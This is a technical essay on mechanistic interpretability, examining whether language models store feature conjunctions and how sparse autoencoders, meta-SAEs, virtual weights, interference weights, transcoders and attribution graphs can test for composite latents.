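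In 2024, an interpretability researcher tried to refute the claim that language models linearly represent exclusive-ors of features even when they have no evident use for them, which the researcher thought absurd. The test used LLaMA-2-13B. Its inputs were statements about which country a city is in, and their negations, half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The probes used the residual stream at layer 14, at the full stop ending each statement.

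A model has no obvious reason to record whether a statement is either Alice's or negated but not both, but the probe for this property was almost perfectly accurate. So were the probes for every other exclusive-or the researcher tried. The result held after the researcher subtracted the averages of the negated and the unnegated statements separately, so that a linear probe could not detect negation itself. It may not hold everywhere, though. In a preliminary attempt on another model, a second researcher combined the Alice/Bob label with the sentiment of product reviews and reached at most 75 percent accuracy on the exclusive-or, compared with more than 90 percent on each part.

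Several explanations treat these directions as by-products. The simplest is that any deep stack of nonlinear layers produces them by chance. The first researcher tested this by shuffling the weights inside LLaMA-2-13B and retraining the probes, and concluded that chance does not explain the directions. The theorem about random layers weakens this conclusion. The exclusive-or of a and b equals a + b − 2ab, so a layer that makes the conjunction readable alongside the parts makes the exclusive-or readable too. Shuffling also scrambles the attention heads that carry "Alice" and "not" to the final full stop, which leaves little there to combine.

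Another explanation is that a probe uses features the model stores because they are useful. A model that stores facts about basketball may represent "is Michael Jordan" in a direction separate from those for the first name and the surname. A probe can then compute the exclusive-or of the two names by adding the name directions and subtracting the conjunction direction twice. "Alice and negated" is not a useful conjunction, but many useful features might each correlate slightly with it, and a probe can add them up. The researcher considered this the most likely account, but doubted that enough such features exist to explain near-perfect accuracy. The interaction could also come from attention heads that help to write both features. Each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so attending more to the source of one feature reduces its contribution to the other.

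Other explanations hold that the model uses some of the combinations. Early layers run before it is settled which combinations later layers will need, so a model might compute many in advance and leave most of them unused. Exclusive-or with negation is plausibly useful, because adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth. That use would not account for a probe target such as the exclusive-or of "contains the word true" and "contains the word banana".

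How well probes generalize gives some indication of how strong these directions are. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "true" using only Alice's statements, on which "true" always agrees with the exclusive-or of "true" and "Bob". If both had equally strong directions, the probe would learn their sum. On Bob's statements the exclusive-or direction would reverse and cancel the "true" direction, leaving the probe at 50 percent accuracy. In the experiment, however, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, so the exclusive-or directions must be weaker than those of the parts, at least for this pair. The principal components of the activations, the directions in which the data vary most, also support this. Negation and the Alice/Bob label appeared along the first and third components, while their exclusive-or became visible only from the sixth onward.

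Later layers could still read these directions even though they are weak, since a component with large weights can respond to a small signal. Later layers ignore most of the exclusive-ors if these are by-products, but at least some later component reads some of them if the model computes them for use. Probe accuracy is the same in both cases. One commenter on the experiment suggested looking at models trained to be sparse or distilled into smaller ones. This might help, since such training should remove unused exclusive-ors and keep the useful ones.

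### Composite latents in a network with known readers

Dictionaries add another source of error because they can return a conjunction even when w = 0. The toy experiment by Anders and colleagues, which demonstrated composite latents, is useful here because we know what reads the model's activations.

The data had two families of two features each, in effect two colours and two shapes, and every input contained one feature from each family. A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions and then tried to recover them. It stored the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. Each of its four output units took a dot product with the direction of a single feature, so the network read only the parts. The SAEs trained on the two-dimensional activations nevertheless found mostly colour-shape pairs. In five runs on the first dataset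 with one hyperparameter setting, only one run recovered any individual feature.

A serious objection to that dataset was that it gave no reason to treat the axes as the true directions. The colour and the shape in each input always had the same strength, so every activation lay on one of the two diagonals between the axes, and the diagonals were the natural description. The lead author agreed that the real features of the data were not the intended ones, and wished the post had started with its second dataset.

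In the second dataset, the strengths of colour and shape varied independently between 0 and 1, so the activations filled a square. The SAEs found pairs even more consistently. A uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction, so the critic was not quite right to argue that the diagonals were again the main directions of variation. The data also contain information about the original axes, because the square's two coordinates are independent along its sides but not along its diagonals. The penalty explains the result better. For strengths x and y, the penalty for separate latents is x + y, which averages 1. For latents along the diagonals, it is √2 times the larger of the two strengths, which averages about 0.94. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so a penalty 6 percent lower is enough to favour the pairs.

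Anders and colleagues also tried to make the SAEs find the separate features. Letting 75 percent of the inputs contain only a colour or only a shape made the SAEs find them more often, but not reliably. A penalty on latents that point in similar directions made no difference. The parts of the network that read these activations used single features throughout, so the composite latents came from the distribution of the inputs and the sparsity penalty. Language models are much larger, and composite latents there may have other causes, but this case shows that a composite latent does not imply that the network reads the combination.

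### Taking composite latents apart

If a latent in a large dictionary is a combination, its decoder direction should be close to a sum of simpler directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on an SAE with 49,152 latents from layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 Small. They trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the first one's decoder directions. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 *meta-latents* and used about four of them to describe each direction.

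Many of the decompositions made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To test the descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a much smaller SAE trained directly on the network's activations, which suggests that some latents in large SAEs are combinations of latents that smaller ones find.

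The meta-SAE explained 55.47 percent of the variance of the decoder directions. Some of the remaining roughly 45 percent could be stored interactions. If the "blue square" latent points along u + v + w, a decomposition into colours and shapes will miss w, the conjunction remainder. But other causes would also leave variance unexplained. With 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 directions, the meta-SAE may lack many genuine parts. Leask and colleagues found direct evidence that smaller dictionaries leave features out. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, and adding latents of this kind to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. The limit of about four meta-latents per direction also cuts off parts that contribute little, and some of each decoder direction is probably noise from training.

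The explained share is no easier to interpret. In the earlier example with two readers, u, v and w were perpendicular and of equal length, so the parts of a latent along u + v + w would explain two thirds of it. Reader A uses only those two thirds, while reader B uses only the third that the decomposition leaves out. A latent fully explained by its parts would be more informative, since a reader cannot use a stored conjunction that is absent from the activations. But the meta-SAE decomposes learned decoder directions, which may miss part of what the network stores.

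The Einstein latent shows why the leftover share may matter. Most of its parts also apply to other famous German physicists. If later layers produce facts that are true only of Einstein, they need something that distinguishes him. The decomposition is compatible with this being either a direction of his own or an unusual combination of common parts that a later neuron detects with a threshold.

### Training a dictionary against decomposable latents

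One could also use a meta-SAE during training to discourage composite latents. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained the two dictionaries together and gave the main SAE an extra penalty for each latent that the meta-SAE could rebuild. The penalty for latent i is

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

where dᵢ is its decoder direction, d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls with the error. It is close to 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds well and close to 0 for one that it cannot rebuild. Training alternated between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so that each kept adapting to the other.

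On layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5 percent, but its reconstruction error was 9.3 percent higher than that of an SAE trained in the same way without the penalty. Replacing the activations with the ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's cross-entropy loss, its error in predicting the next token, by 2.5 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the jointly trained SAE. Scores for automatically generated explanations of the latents improved by 7.6 percent on average, but the jointly trained SAE's latent scored higher in only 51.6 percent of the matched pairs. A stronger penalty increased both the correlations and the reconstruction error. Levinson suggested that so strong a penalty forces directions apart even when they share real structure.

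The case studies show that the method separates meanings, which is a different task from separating the parts of a conjunction. In the ordinary SAE, one latent fired for "too" whether it meant "excessively" or "also", while the joint SAE had a latent for each sense. In a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for food and two for web browsers. A latent that covers two senses fires when either is present, whereas a "blue square" latent fires only when both of its parts are present. Splitting the "blue square" latent would therefore replace one active latent with two, and Levinson gave no example of such a split.

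The penalty's effect on a composite latent is also uncertain. The SAE could drop "blue square" and use latents for blue and square, or it could keep a latent for blue squares and turn its direction away from blue and square. If w is not zero, the second option might leave a latent for the interaction, which would be a good result. If w is zero, the direction would have to turn toward something irrelevant, and the reconstruction would suffer. The penalty favors directions that are hard to rebuild from the others, and it does not involve later layers. The cross-entropy figures do, because they measure how well the network performs with each reconstruction, but Levinson used them only to evaluate the finished dictionaries. End-to-end training includes such a measure in the loss.

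### Whether latents survive combination

If a dictionary had separate latents for colours and shapes, describing a shovel as yellow would add the latents for yellow and leave those for shovel in place. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first on synthetic data and then on language models.

Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic activations that were sums of known, nearly perpendicular feature directions. There were up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, and each feature was present 20 percent of the time. They compared the latents active when two features were both present with the combined set of latents active for each feature alone. The overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, the overlap was poor for small dictionaries and rose sharply once there were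 about as many latents as features, or sometimes earlier.

The results differ from those of the colour-and-shape experiment because the data differ. Here the features occurred independently, and with 100 features, about 20 were present at a time. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a latent for every pair would make the description far less sparse. The activations were also additive by construction. The experiment shows that an SAE can keep its latents stable when the data don't favour combining them, but it doesn't show what happens when the network stores an interaction.

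In language models, the latents were much less stable. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active on the noun in prompts such as "This is a shovel" with those active when one to five compatible adjectives were added. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the latents active for the plain noun disappeared, and more adjectives removed more of them. The pattern was similar across models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and several kinds of SAE. The loss occurred even in SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents. In SAEs that do, some loss is unavoidable because each new latent displaces an old one.

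An interaction in the activations would change which latents fire, but so would a dictionary that replaces a "shovel" latent with a "yellow shovel" latent while the activations stay additive. A change in latents therefore doesn't show by itself that the models store "yellow shovel" as a unit. Bolik and colleagues doubted that such replacement explains most of the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce replacement showed the same trends. They also doubted that simple interference between overlapping directions was enough to explain it.

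Two further measurements suggest that much of the loss is gradual. In the smallest model, most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to their firing threshold at the noun, and only a few were strongly negative. In its middle layers, about 60 percent of all lost latents had been active at some earlier layer. The model may already have used the information they carried, or switched to a different representation of it. Counting active latents cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Measuring w directly, from the average activations with and without each adjective, would at least show whether the combination changes the activations in ways the parts do not predict.

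### When sparsity favours the parts

Better data or a better penalty might make the dictionaries that returned pairs return the parts instead, but the earlier counterexample from the discussion of *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives reason to doubt that the network uses those parts. The counterexample has two families of nine features, with an average of three active in each. A dictionary of pairs needs 81 latents, with nine active at a time, while the sparser dictionary of separate features needs 18, with six active.

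When k features are active in each of two families, such as colour and shape, a dictionary of pairs has k² active entries and a dictionary of single features has 2k. The pair dictionary is sparser when k is 1, as with one colour and one shape per object. The two tie at k = 2, and the single-feature dictionary is sparser from k = 3 onward. So whether a dictionary contains "blue square" or separate entries for "blue" and "square" can depend on how many colours and shapes tend to occur together, even if later layers treat colour and shape the same way in every case.

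The outcome also depends on how the SAE measures sparsity. Take perpendicular features of strength 1, with exactly three active in each family. The separate dictionary needs a total latent strength of 6. The dictionary of pairs can rebuild the same activation with nine latents at about 0.47 each, a total of about 4.24, so an L1 penalty would still be lower for the pairs. The pairs lose this advantage when the number of active features in each family varies. An activation with two colours and four shapes contains more shape than colour, and latents that each add equal amounts of both cannot reproduce it. The reconstruction error then pushes the SAE toward separate features.

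These considerations determine which dictionary best describes the activations, but the network may not use that dictionary. A later layer might have to respond to 40 of the 81 pairs and ignore the other 41, with no simple rule about the parts to separate the two groups. A single neuron can do this if its input has a unit for each pair, but not if its input has only separate features for the parts, as in Olah's example of black circles and white triangles. A network with such a task would benefit from storing and reading all 81 combinations, even though an SAE trained on the same activations may return only the 18 parts.

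## Evidence from the weights of later layers

A trained network's weights are fixed, so a researcher can calculate how strongly a later reader would respond to any direction without running the network. For a composite latent, the researcher splits its direction into the components and the remainder, then multiplies each piece by the weights of every later reader. Many of the resulting numbers have little to do with what the network computes, and their size alone doesn't show which ones matter.

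### Virtual weights

The residual stream only adds vectors together, so any two layers have a direct connection, even if many others lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called the strength of such a connection a *virtual weight* and computed it by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. For two learned features, it is a single dot product,

V = e · d

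where d is the earlier feature's decoder vector and e is the later feature's encoder vector. For a neuron, the input weights r take the place of e.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this product to connect the features of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. On a given input, the earlier feature adds its activation times V to the later feature's input. Only the activation changes from one input to the next.

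A feature can also reach a reader at another token position through an attention head. The head's value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O transform the vector on the way, so the virtual weight becomes

V = e · (W_O W_V d)

and its effect on a given input also depends on how much the head attends to the earlier position. A direction's influence on the attention itself is harder to reduce to one number. The query and key maps enter the score as a product, (W_Q x) · (W_K y), so a direction in x has a virtual weight only in combination with some direction in y.

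### Splitting a composite latent's direction

A virtual weight from "blue square" to a later reader combines the reader's responses to blue, to square and to anything else in the latent's direction. Separating these responses takes four steps.

1. Choose directions c₁ for blue and c₂ for square. These can be the decoder vectors of simpler latents, or the differences u and v between average activations.
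2. Find the numbers β₁ and β₂ that bring β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ as close as possible to the composite latent's decoder vector d. The leftover vector ρ = d − β₁c₁ − β₂c₂ is then perpendicular to both components.
3. For each later reader, compute r · d = (β₁ r · c₁ + β₂ r · c₂) + r · ρ. The bracket is the reader's response to the parts, and the last term is its response to the remainder.
4. Draw many random directions with the same length as ρ, also perpendicular to the components, and compute their dot products with the same readers.

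If the latent points along u + v + w, then ρ points along the conjunction remainder. The split correctly distinguishes the two readers from the earlier example. All of the virtual weight comes from the parts for reader A, which computes the conjunction from them, and from ρ for reader B, which reads a stored conjunction.

No published study appears to have run this test on a composite latent. Leask and colleagues nearly made the split with their meta-SAEs, which leave part of each decoder direction unexplained. The remaining step would be to multiply that part by the weights of later layers.

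The random directions are needed because no two directions in a real network are exactly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. With 9,216 readers in a later layer, the largest cosine will typically be about 0.08 by chance, or roughly four standard deviations. This maximum grows slowly with the number of readers, reaching about 0.10 for a million.

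A cosine of 0.3 with ρ would therefore be hard to explain as chance, but a neuron that does read ρ could have a much smaller one. A neuron that reads k perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of 1/√k with each. For 100 directions the cosine is 0.10, barely above the chance maximum, and for 400 it is 0.05, which many unrelated neurons will exceed. Errors in ρ reduce the measured cosine further. If training noise in the dictionary leaves ρ with a cosine of only 0.5 to the true remainder, a neuron with a cosine of 0.2 to the true remainder will have a cosine of about 0.1 with ρ. Later layers could therefore read the conjunction even if no neuron is an outlier.

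Comparing ρ with random directions can also produce false positives. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and the weights that produce the final predictions mostly use a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. If ρ lies in a part of the stream that many parts of the network use, it may have large dot products with readers that have nothing to do with blue squares. The remainders of unrelated composite latents would be a stricter comparison, because they share these general properties with ρ. The set of components must also be complete. If it leaves out size, for example, and size correlates with the conjunction in the data, readers of size will appear to read the conjunction.

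Some components that read ρ may do so only to remove it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads clear space in the residual stream by reading information and writing its negative. If a neuron's output vector points along −ρ, that suggests the neuron is erasing the remainder, and any use of the conjunction would have to come from other components.

For attention heads, one can compare the length of W_V ρ, W_Q ρ or W_K ρ with the lengths random directions produce. If a head reads 128 of the 2,304 dimensions with equal weight, a random direction keeps about 24 percent of its length. A head that keeps much more of ρ could be moving the conjunction to another position or using it to decide where to attend.

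### Interference weights

A dot product far above chance may still play no useful part in the network's computation. When features share dimensions in superposition, the connections between them have to share dimensions too. Some virtual weights, called *interference weights*, are side effects of this sharing and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated them in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover each one. If W is the matrix that compresses the features, the virtual weights between the features going in and those coming out are

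U = WᵀW

Ideally, U would connect each feature only to itself, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That matrix has rank 100, but U is a product that passes through 20 dimensions, so its rank is at most 20. If the network stores all 100 features at length one, the connections between different features must have a root mean square of at least 0.20, however the network is trained.

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. One treats each observed weight as the sum of an ideal weight and an interference term. The other counts a weight as interference if setting it alone to zero does not increase the loss. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were large and positive in both networks, while the interference weights varied independently. This suggests checking whether a connection that appears to read a remainder also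 appears in a separately trained model. The check isn't conclusive, because in some of their setups both networks learned the same arrangement of features, and interference would then reappear too.

In the 100-feature network, real weights were mostly larger than interference weights, so a simple size threshold would have separated them fairly well. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, in which the network had to approximate a sparse set of connections between 128 features using only 16 dimensions. Here the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, as they appear to in language models. They also tested two groups of features that never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. A network gains little from separating features that never occur together, so the strongest connections can be between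 unrelated features. They presented all of this as preliminary work, to be treated with low confidence.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proposes a better way to rank the weights in such a network. The paper tests each ranking method by keeping the highest-ranked weights, setting the rest to zero and measuring the loss. Its own method produced the cleanest curve and at some settings reached a lower loss than the original network, which is possible because some of the original weights were increasing the loss. These results are encouraging, but the method needs the loss on data to learn the ranking, and the test involved only 128 × 128 virtual weights.

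### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, trained on English text and code. The model had one layer and no normalization, so multiplying its matrices gave its virtual weights exactly. They replaced the MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and *logits*, the scores the model converts into next-token probabilities. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

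Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. If a lists how much the weight adds to each logit on a given input, the effectiveness is

½ E[Var_p(a)]

where Var_p is the variance of those additions under the model's predicted probabilities p, and E is the average over inputs. The formula estimates how far the predictions would move if the weight were missing. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why the formula uses a variance. For a weight V from a feature with activation s to a single logit whose token has probability p, it becomes

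½ V² E[s² p(1 − p)]

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the token it promotes is never plausible when the feature is active. At equal activation, a weight of 2 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 is about 400 times less effective than a weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.2. Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight on about 537 million tokens.

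A weight's *helpfulness* is how much removing it increases the loss on average. A weight with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse. Because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, determining the sign requires a lot of data. The calculation is also compute-intensive for weights that feed features or attention patterns, so Turner and colleagues estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights on a billion tokens.

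Their clearest example of interference involves the token "IN", as in the capitalized word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model has to complete with "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the predictions, it makes them worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second.

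Weight size was a better guide in other cases. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and promoted a Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words had its largest weights toward Arabic-script tokens, and these were ineffective and harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

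Of the sampled weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness and 12.7 percent had no effect. The remaining 40 percent or so had a negative average, although many of those values were indistinguishable from zero. The combined effect of the harmful weights on the loss was about 8 percent of that of the helpful ones. These figures cover weights of all sizes, and Turner and colleagues reported individual cases but no overall percentage for large weights alone. There is a hint about large weights in earlier work at Anthropic on an 18-layer model, where even beyond the 99.9999th percentile of positive virtual weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

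Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights in the one-layer model raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, on a test loss of 3.38. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights. Turner and colleagues concluded that discarding interference would not be enough to make the model readable, and that it needs a better set of units. They thought a good set would let a researcher discard the vast majority of connections and keep a few helpful ones.

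Another way to compare composite latents with separate ones is to count the helpful connections each dictionary needs. The count is lower for the dictionary whose units match what the later layers use. Choosing the dictionary this way is close to Apollo Research's proposal to choose the simplest causal graph. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for composite latents.

One of the case studies shows another way dot products can mislead. A feature in the model fired on newline characters in code, but its largest positive inputs came from the token's position in the text. These inputs were almost irrelevant, because attention carried a second position signal to the feature that nearly cancelled the first. The sum of the two signals was close to constant and reached at most about 30 percent of the feature's threshold. The feature distinguished newlines from spaces through negative weights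 from whitespace tokens, which raised the attention input it needed to fire. A remainder could be cancelled in the same way. A neuron may have a large r · ρ while an attention head reads the same remainder and sends the neuron an equal and opposite signal.

### Reweighting by co-activation

Measuring helpfulness for every weight is out of reach in a large model, so the Anthropic group has also used a cheaper filter, *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA). It multiplies the virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t by a measure of how often they are active together:

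TWERA = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. If the two features are never active together, the fraction is zero and the connection drops out of the ranking, however large V is. This removes many interference weights, and Turner and colleagues found that a related measure agreed closely with effectiveness in their model.

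For composite latents, however, the fraction makes TWERA depend on co-occurrence in the data, which a test of weights should avoid. Suppose a reader responds only to blue, and equally to every blue object. Its TWERA from the "blue square" latent is proportional to the share of blue objects that are squares. If that share rises from 50 to 90 percent, the TWERA becomes 1.8 times as large, although the network has not changed. The co-occurrence that produces composite latents therefore also affects how TWERA ranks their connections.

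TWERA also doesn't help distinguish reader A from reader B. Both are active only for blue squares, so the fraction is the same for each, and their results differ only because V is larger for A. Splitting V into parts and remainder before applying TWERA would distinguish the readers, but the fraction would multiply both pieces equally and add nothing to the comparison.

Connections that prevent a target from firing are harder for TWERA to measure. Suppose a reader has r · u = 1, r · v = 0 and r · w = −1, with a threshold of zero. It fires for blue circles but not for blue squares, because the stored conjunction cancels the input from blue. The reader depends on w, but TWERA assigns the connection a value of zero because the reader and the "blue square" latent are never active together.

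A researcher still needs some data, because whether a weight is interference depends on its effect on the model's behaviour, and a weight that is useless on one kind of text could matter on another. The choice of data statistic matters. Helpfulness depends on the loss, so a connection doesn't score highly simply because two features occur together. Olah and colleagues expected such compute-intensive measurements to be feasible for small numbers of weights in real models, and the splitting test would need only a few. A researcher could take the readers with the largest r · ρ, remove only that term from each reader's input whenever the composite latent is active, and measure the change in loss. A reliable increase in loss would show that the model benefits from that reader's response to the remainder.

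### What researchers have read from the weights of larger models

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the transcoder features of three language models from their weights, with a method called WeightLens. They computed the virtual weights to each feature from every vocabulary token and every feature in earlier layers, and kept only the outliers. The cutoff was three standard deviations from the average for connections from earlier features, and 4 or 4.5 for connections from tokens, depending on the model. They then passed each candidate token through the model and kept it only if the feature fired.

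The final step uses activations, so WeightLens doesn't rely on weights alone, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues gave good reasons for adding it. If the virtual weights followed a normal distribution, about 20 features in an earlier layer of 16,000 would exceed the three-standard-deviation threshold by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature that fires on variants of the word "all" had its strongest connections to the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. Two strong connections to the same feature from features in earlier layers were more meaningful. Both also appeared when the researchers traced how the model processed a sentence containing "all", and one of the earlier features responded directly to "all" and its capitalized forms.

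Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoided TWERA because its values depend on the dataset and can differ greatly from the underlying weights. Their method, WeightLens, produced validated descriptions for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features respond to specific contexts instead of particular tokens. These results suggest that the raw weights contain much usable information, though mostly about features that respond to single tokens.

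Conjunctions are harder for this method. One feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B fires on Python code that draws plots, and it has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". The connection makes sense, but the word "plots" alone does not activate the layer 3 feature, so WeightLens rejected the token. This would be expected if the feature needs both a plotting word and a code context to cross its threshold. Reader A would fail the same check, since neither blue nor square activates it alone. Validating a conjunction would require presenting the parts together as well as separately, and even then the test would show only that the reader responds to the combination, which both A and B do.

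### Decomposing the weights themselves

The methods so far start with a dictionary of activations and use the weights to find how its units connect. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits the weights themselves into pieces that each carry out part of the network's computation. Since a later layer's weights determine what it reads, these pieces might show whether the layer has one mechanism for blue squares or separate mechanisms for blue and for square.

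Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits a network's parameters into components. As Turner and colleagues summarize the method, the components must add up to the original parameters, only a few should be active on any input, and each should be as simple as possible, involving few matrices and few dimensions within them. A later method, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses the simplest possible matrices as components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It estimates how much each component matters on a given input by randomly removing components and checking the effect. Researchers have since extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2. Local loss landscape decomposition instead looks for groups of parameters that account for how the loss changes on individual inputs.

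These requirements do not settle the question on their own, as reader A shows. Its weights for blue and square could form two components, one for each attribute, or a single component that reads their sum. A outputs zero for a blue circle with or without its weight on blue, and for a red square with or without its weight on square, so neither input needs an active component. A blue square needs both weights, so it requires two active components if the weights are separate and one if they are combined. The single component reads one direction, so it is just as simple, and the preference for few active components favours it. The decomposition would then return one component for A and one for B, each active only on blue squares.

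Like the sparsity penalty on activations, the preference for few active pieces merges parts that always matter together. If other neurons in the layer read blue on its own, a shared component for blue might become the better choice. Unlike a composite latent, though, a component of the weights specifies the direction the reader uses. A's component reads along u + v and has zero dot product with the remainder, while B's reads along w. Applying the splitting test to the component's input direction would therefore distinguish the two.

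Olah and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about decomposing weights into sums. Suppose a network must double each of two features and stores them at opposite ends of a single dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. In this example, a researcher could treat the shared weight as one component. But when features overlap only partly, their mechanisms share weights only partly, and Olah and colleagues suspected that the combined weight may then be closer to the larger of the two than to their sum. If so, a method that requires components to sum to the original weights could misdescribe mechanisms that share dimensions, as the mechanisms for blue, square and blue square probably do.

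Turner and colleagues also expected interference to affect these methods, because multiplying one component's output by a later component's input again gives a virtual weight through the shared stream. Their survey of the field mentions no decomposition that has separated a stored conjunction from its parts. A network with known readers of both kinds, like A and B, would be a natural test case because the correct components would be known in advance.

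## Evidence from transcoders and attribution graphs

A virtual weight is the same for every input, so a list of virtual weights includes many connections that the network never uses. An attribution graph contains only the features active on one prompt, so two features that never fire together never share an edge. This removes much of the interference. The graphs also trace effects through several steps, from the prompt to the output, so a researcher can check whether a conjunction formed in the middle of the network affects anything later.

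### Replacing an MLP layer

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder takes the input x of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

MLP(x) ≈ c + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The encoder vector eᵢ determines what feature *i* reads, and the decoder vector dᵢ determines what it writes. Training again balances reconstruction error against feature activity.

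In a sparse autoencoder, the decoder of a "blue square" unit must account for the whole activation, including blue and square. A transcoder unit only has to supply what the MLP layer adds, because the residual stream already carries blue and square. Suppose a transcoder feature N fires only for blue squares. It adds a multiple of its decoder to the average activation for blue squares and nothing to the other three averages, so its whole contribution goes into the interaction term w. A later component that responds to N's output is therefore responding to some of the interaction, although that portion may still lie along the directions of blue and square.

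In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used *cross-layer transcoders*. Each feature in these transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for each later one. They trained versions with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's small production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest version for the 18-layer model had about 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. When this transcoder replaced the model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

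Half is too few for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues built the graphs from a corrected version, which adds the transcoder's errors on each prompt back in as constants. This version reproduces the model's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same steps.

### Computing an edge

They also froze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values for the prompt. With these fixed, everything between the output of one feature and the input of another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a later target t at the same token position is

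A = a_s (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the source's activation. For a cross-layer transcoder, d_s is the sum of the vectors that the source writes before the target reads. Attention heads add further terms, which are the virtual weights through those heads scaled by the source's activation and the frozen attention. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, apart from constants.

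Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Their default settings remove about 90 percent of the nodes and lose about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

Freezing the normalization helps with one of the false positives described earlier, in which rescaling made a reader respond only to blue squares although no layer had stored the conjunction. A graph for a blue square would show edges to that reader from the baseline, blue and square, but no conjunctive node, which correctly describes what is in the stream. The graph would not explain why the same reader does not respond to a blue circle, because that depends on the rescaling, which is frozen.

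### The pattern to look for

If a later feature T uses a stored conjunction, "blue" and "square" should both have edges to a conjunctive node N, and N should have an edge to T. The parts should have no direct edges to T.

The missing edges matter because the edge from N uses N's whole decoder, including any portion that lies along the parts. Suppose N fires at strength 1 and writes u + n, where u is the unit direction for blue and n is a unit vector perpendicular to both parts. If one later feature reads u and another reads n, both receive an edge of 1 from N, although the first is only a blue detector that receives extra blue input when the object is square. Only the first also receives an edge from the "blue" feature, which distinguishes the two. If T has zero weight on both parts, its whole edge from N must come from the portion of N's decoder outside the span of the two part directions.

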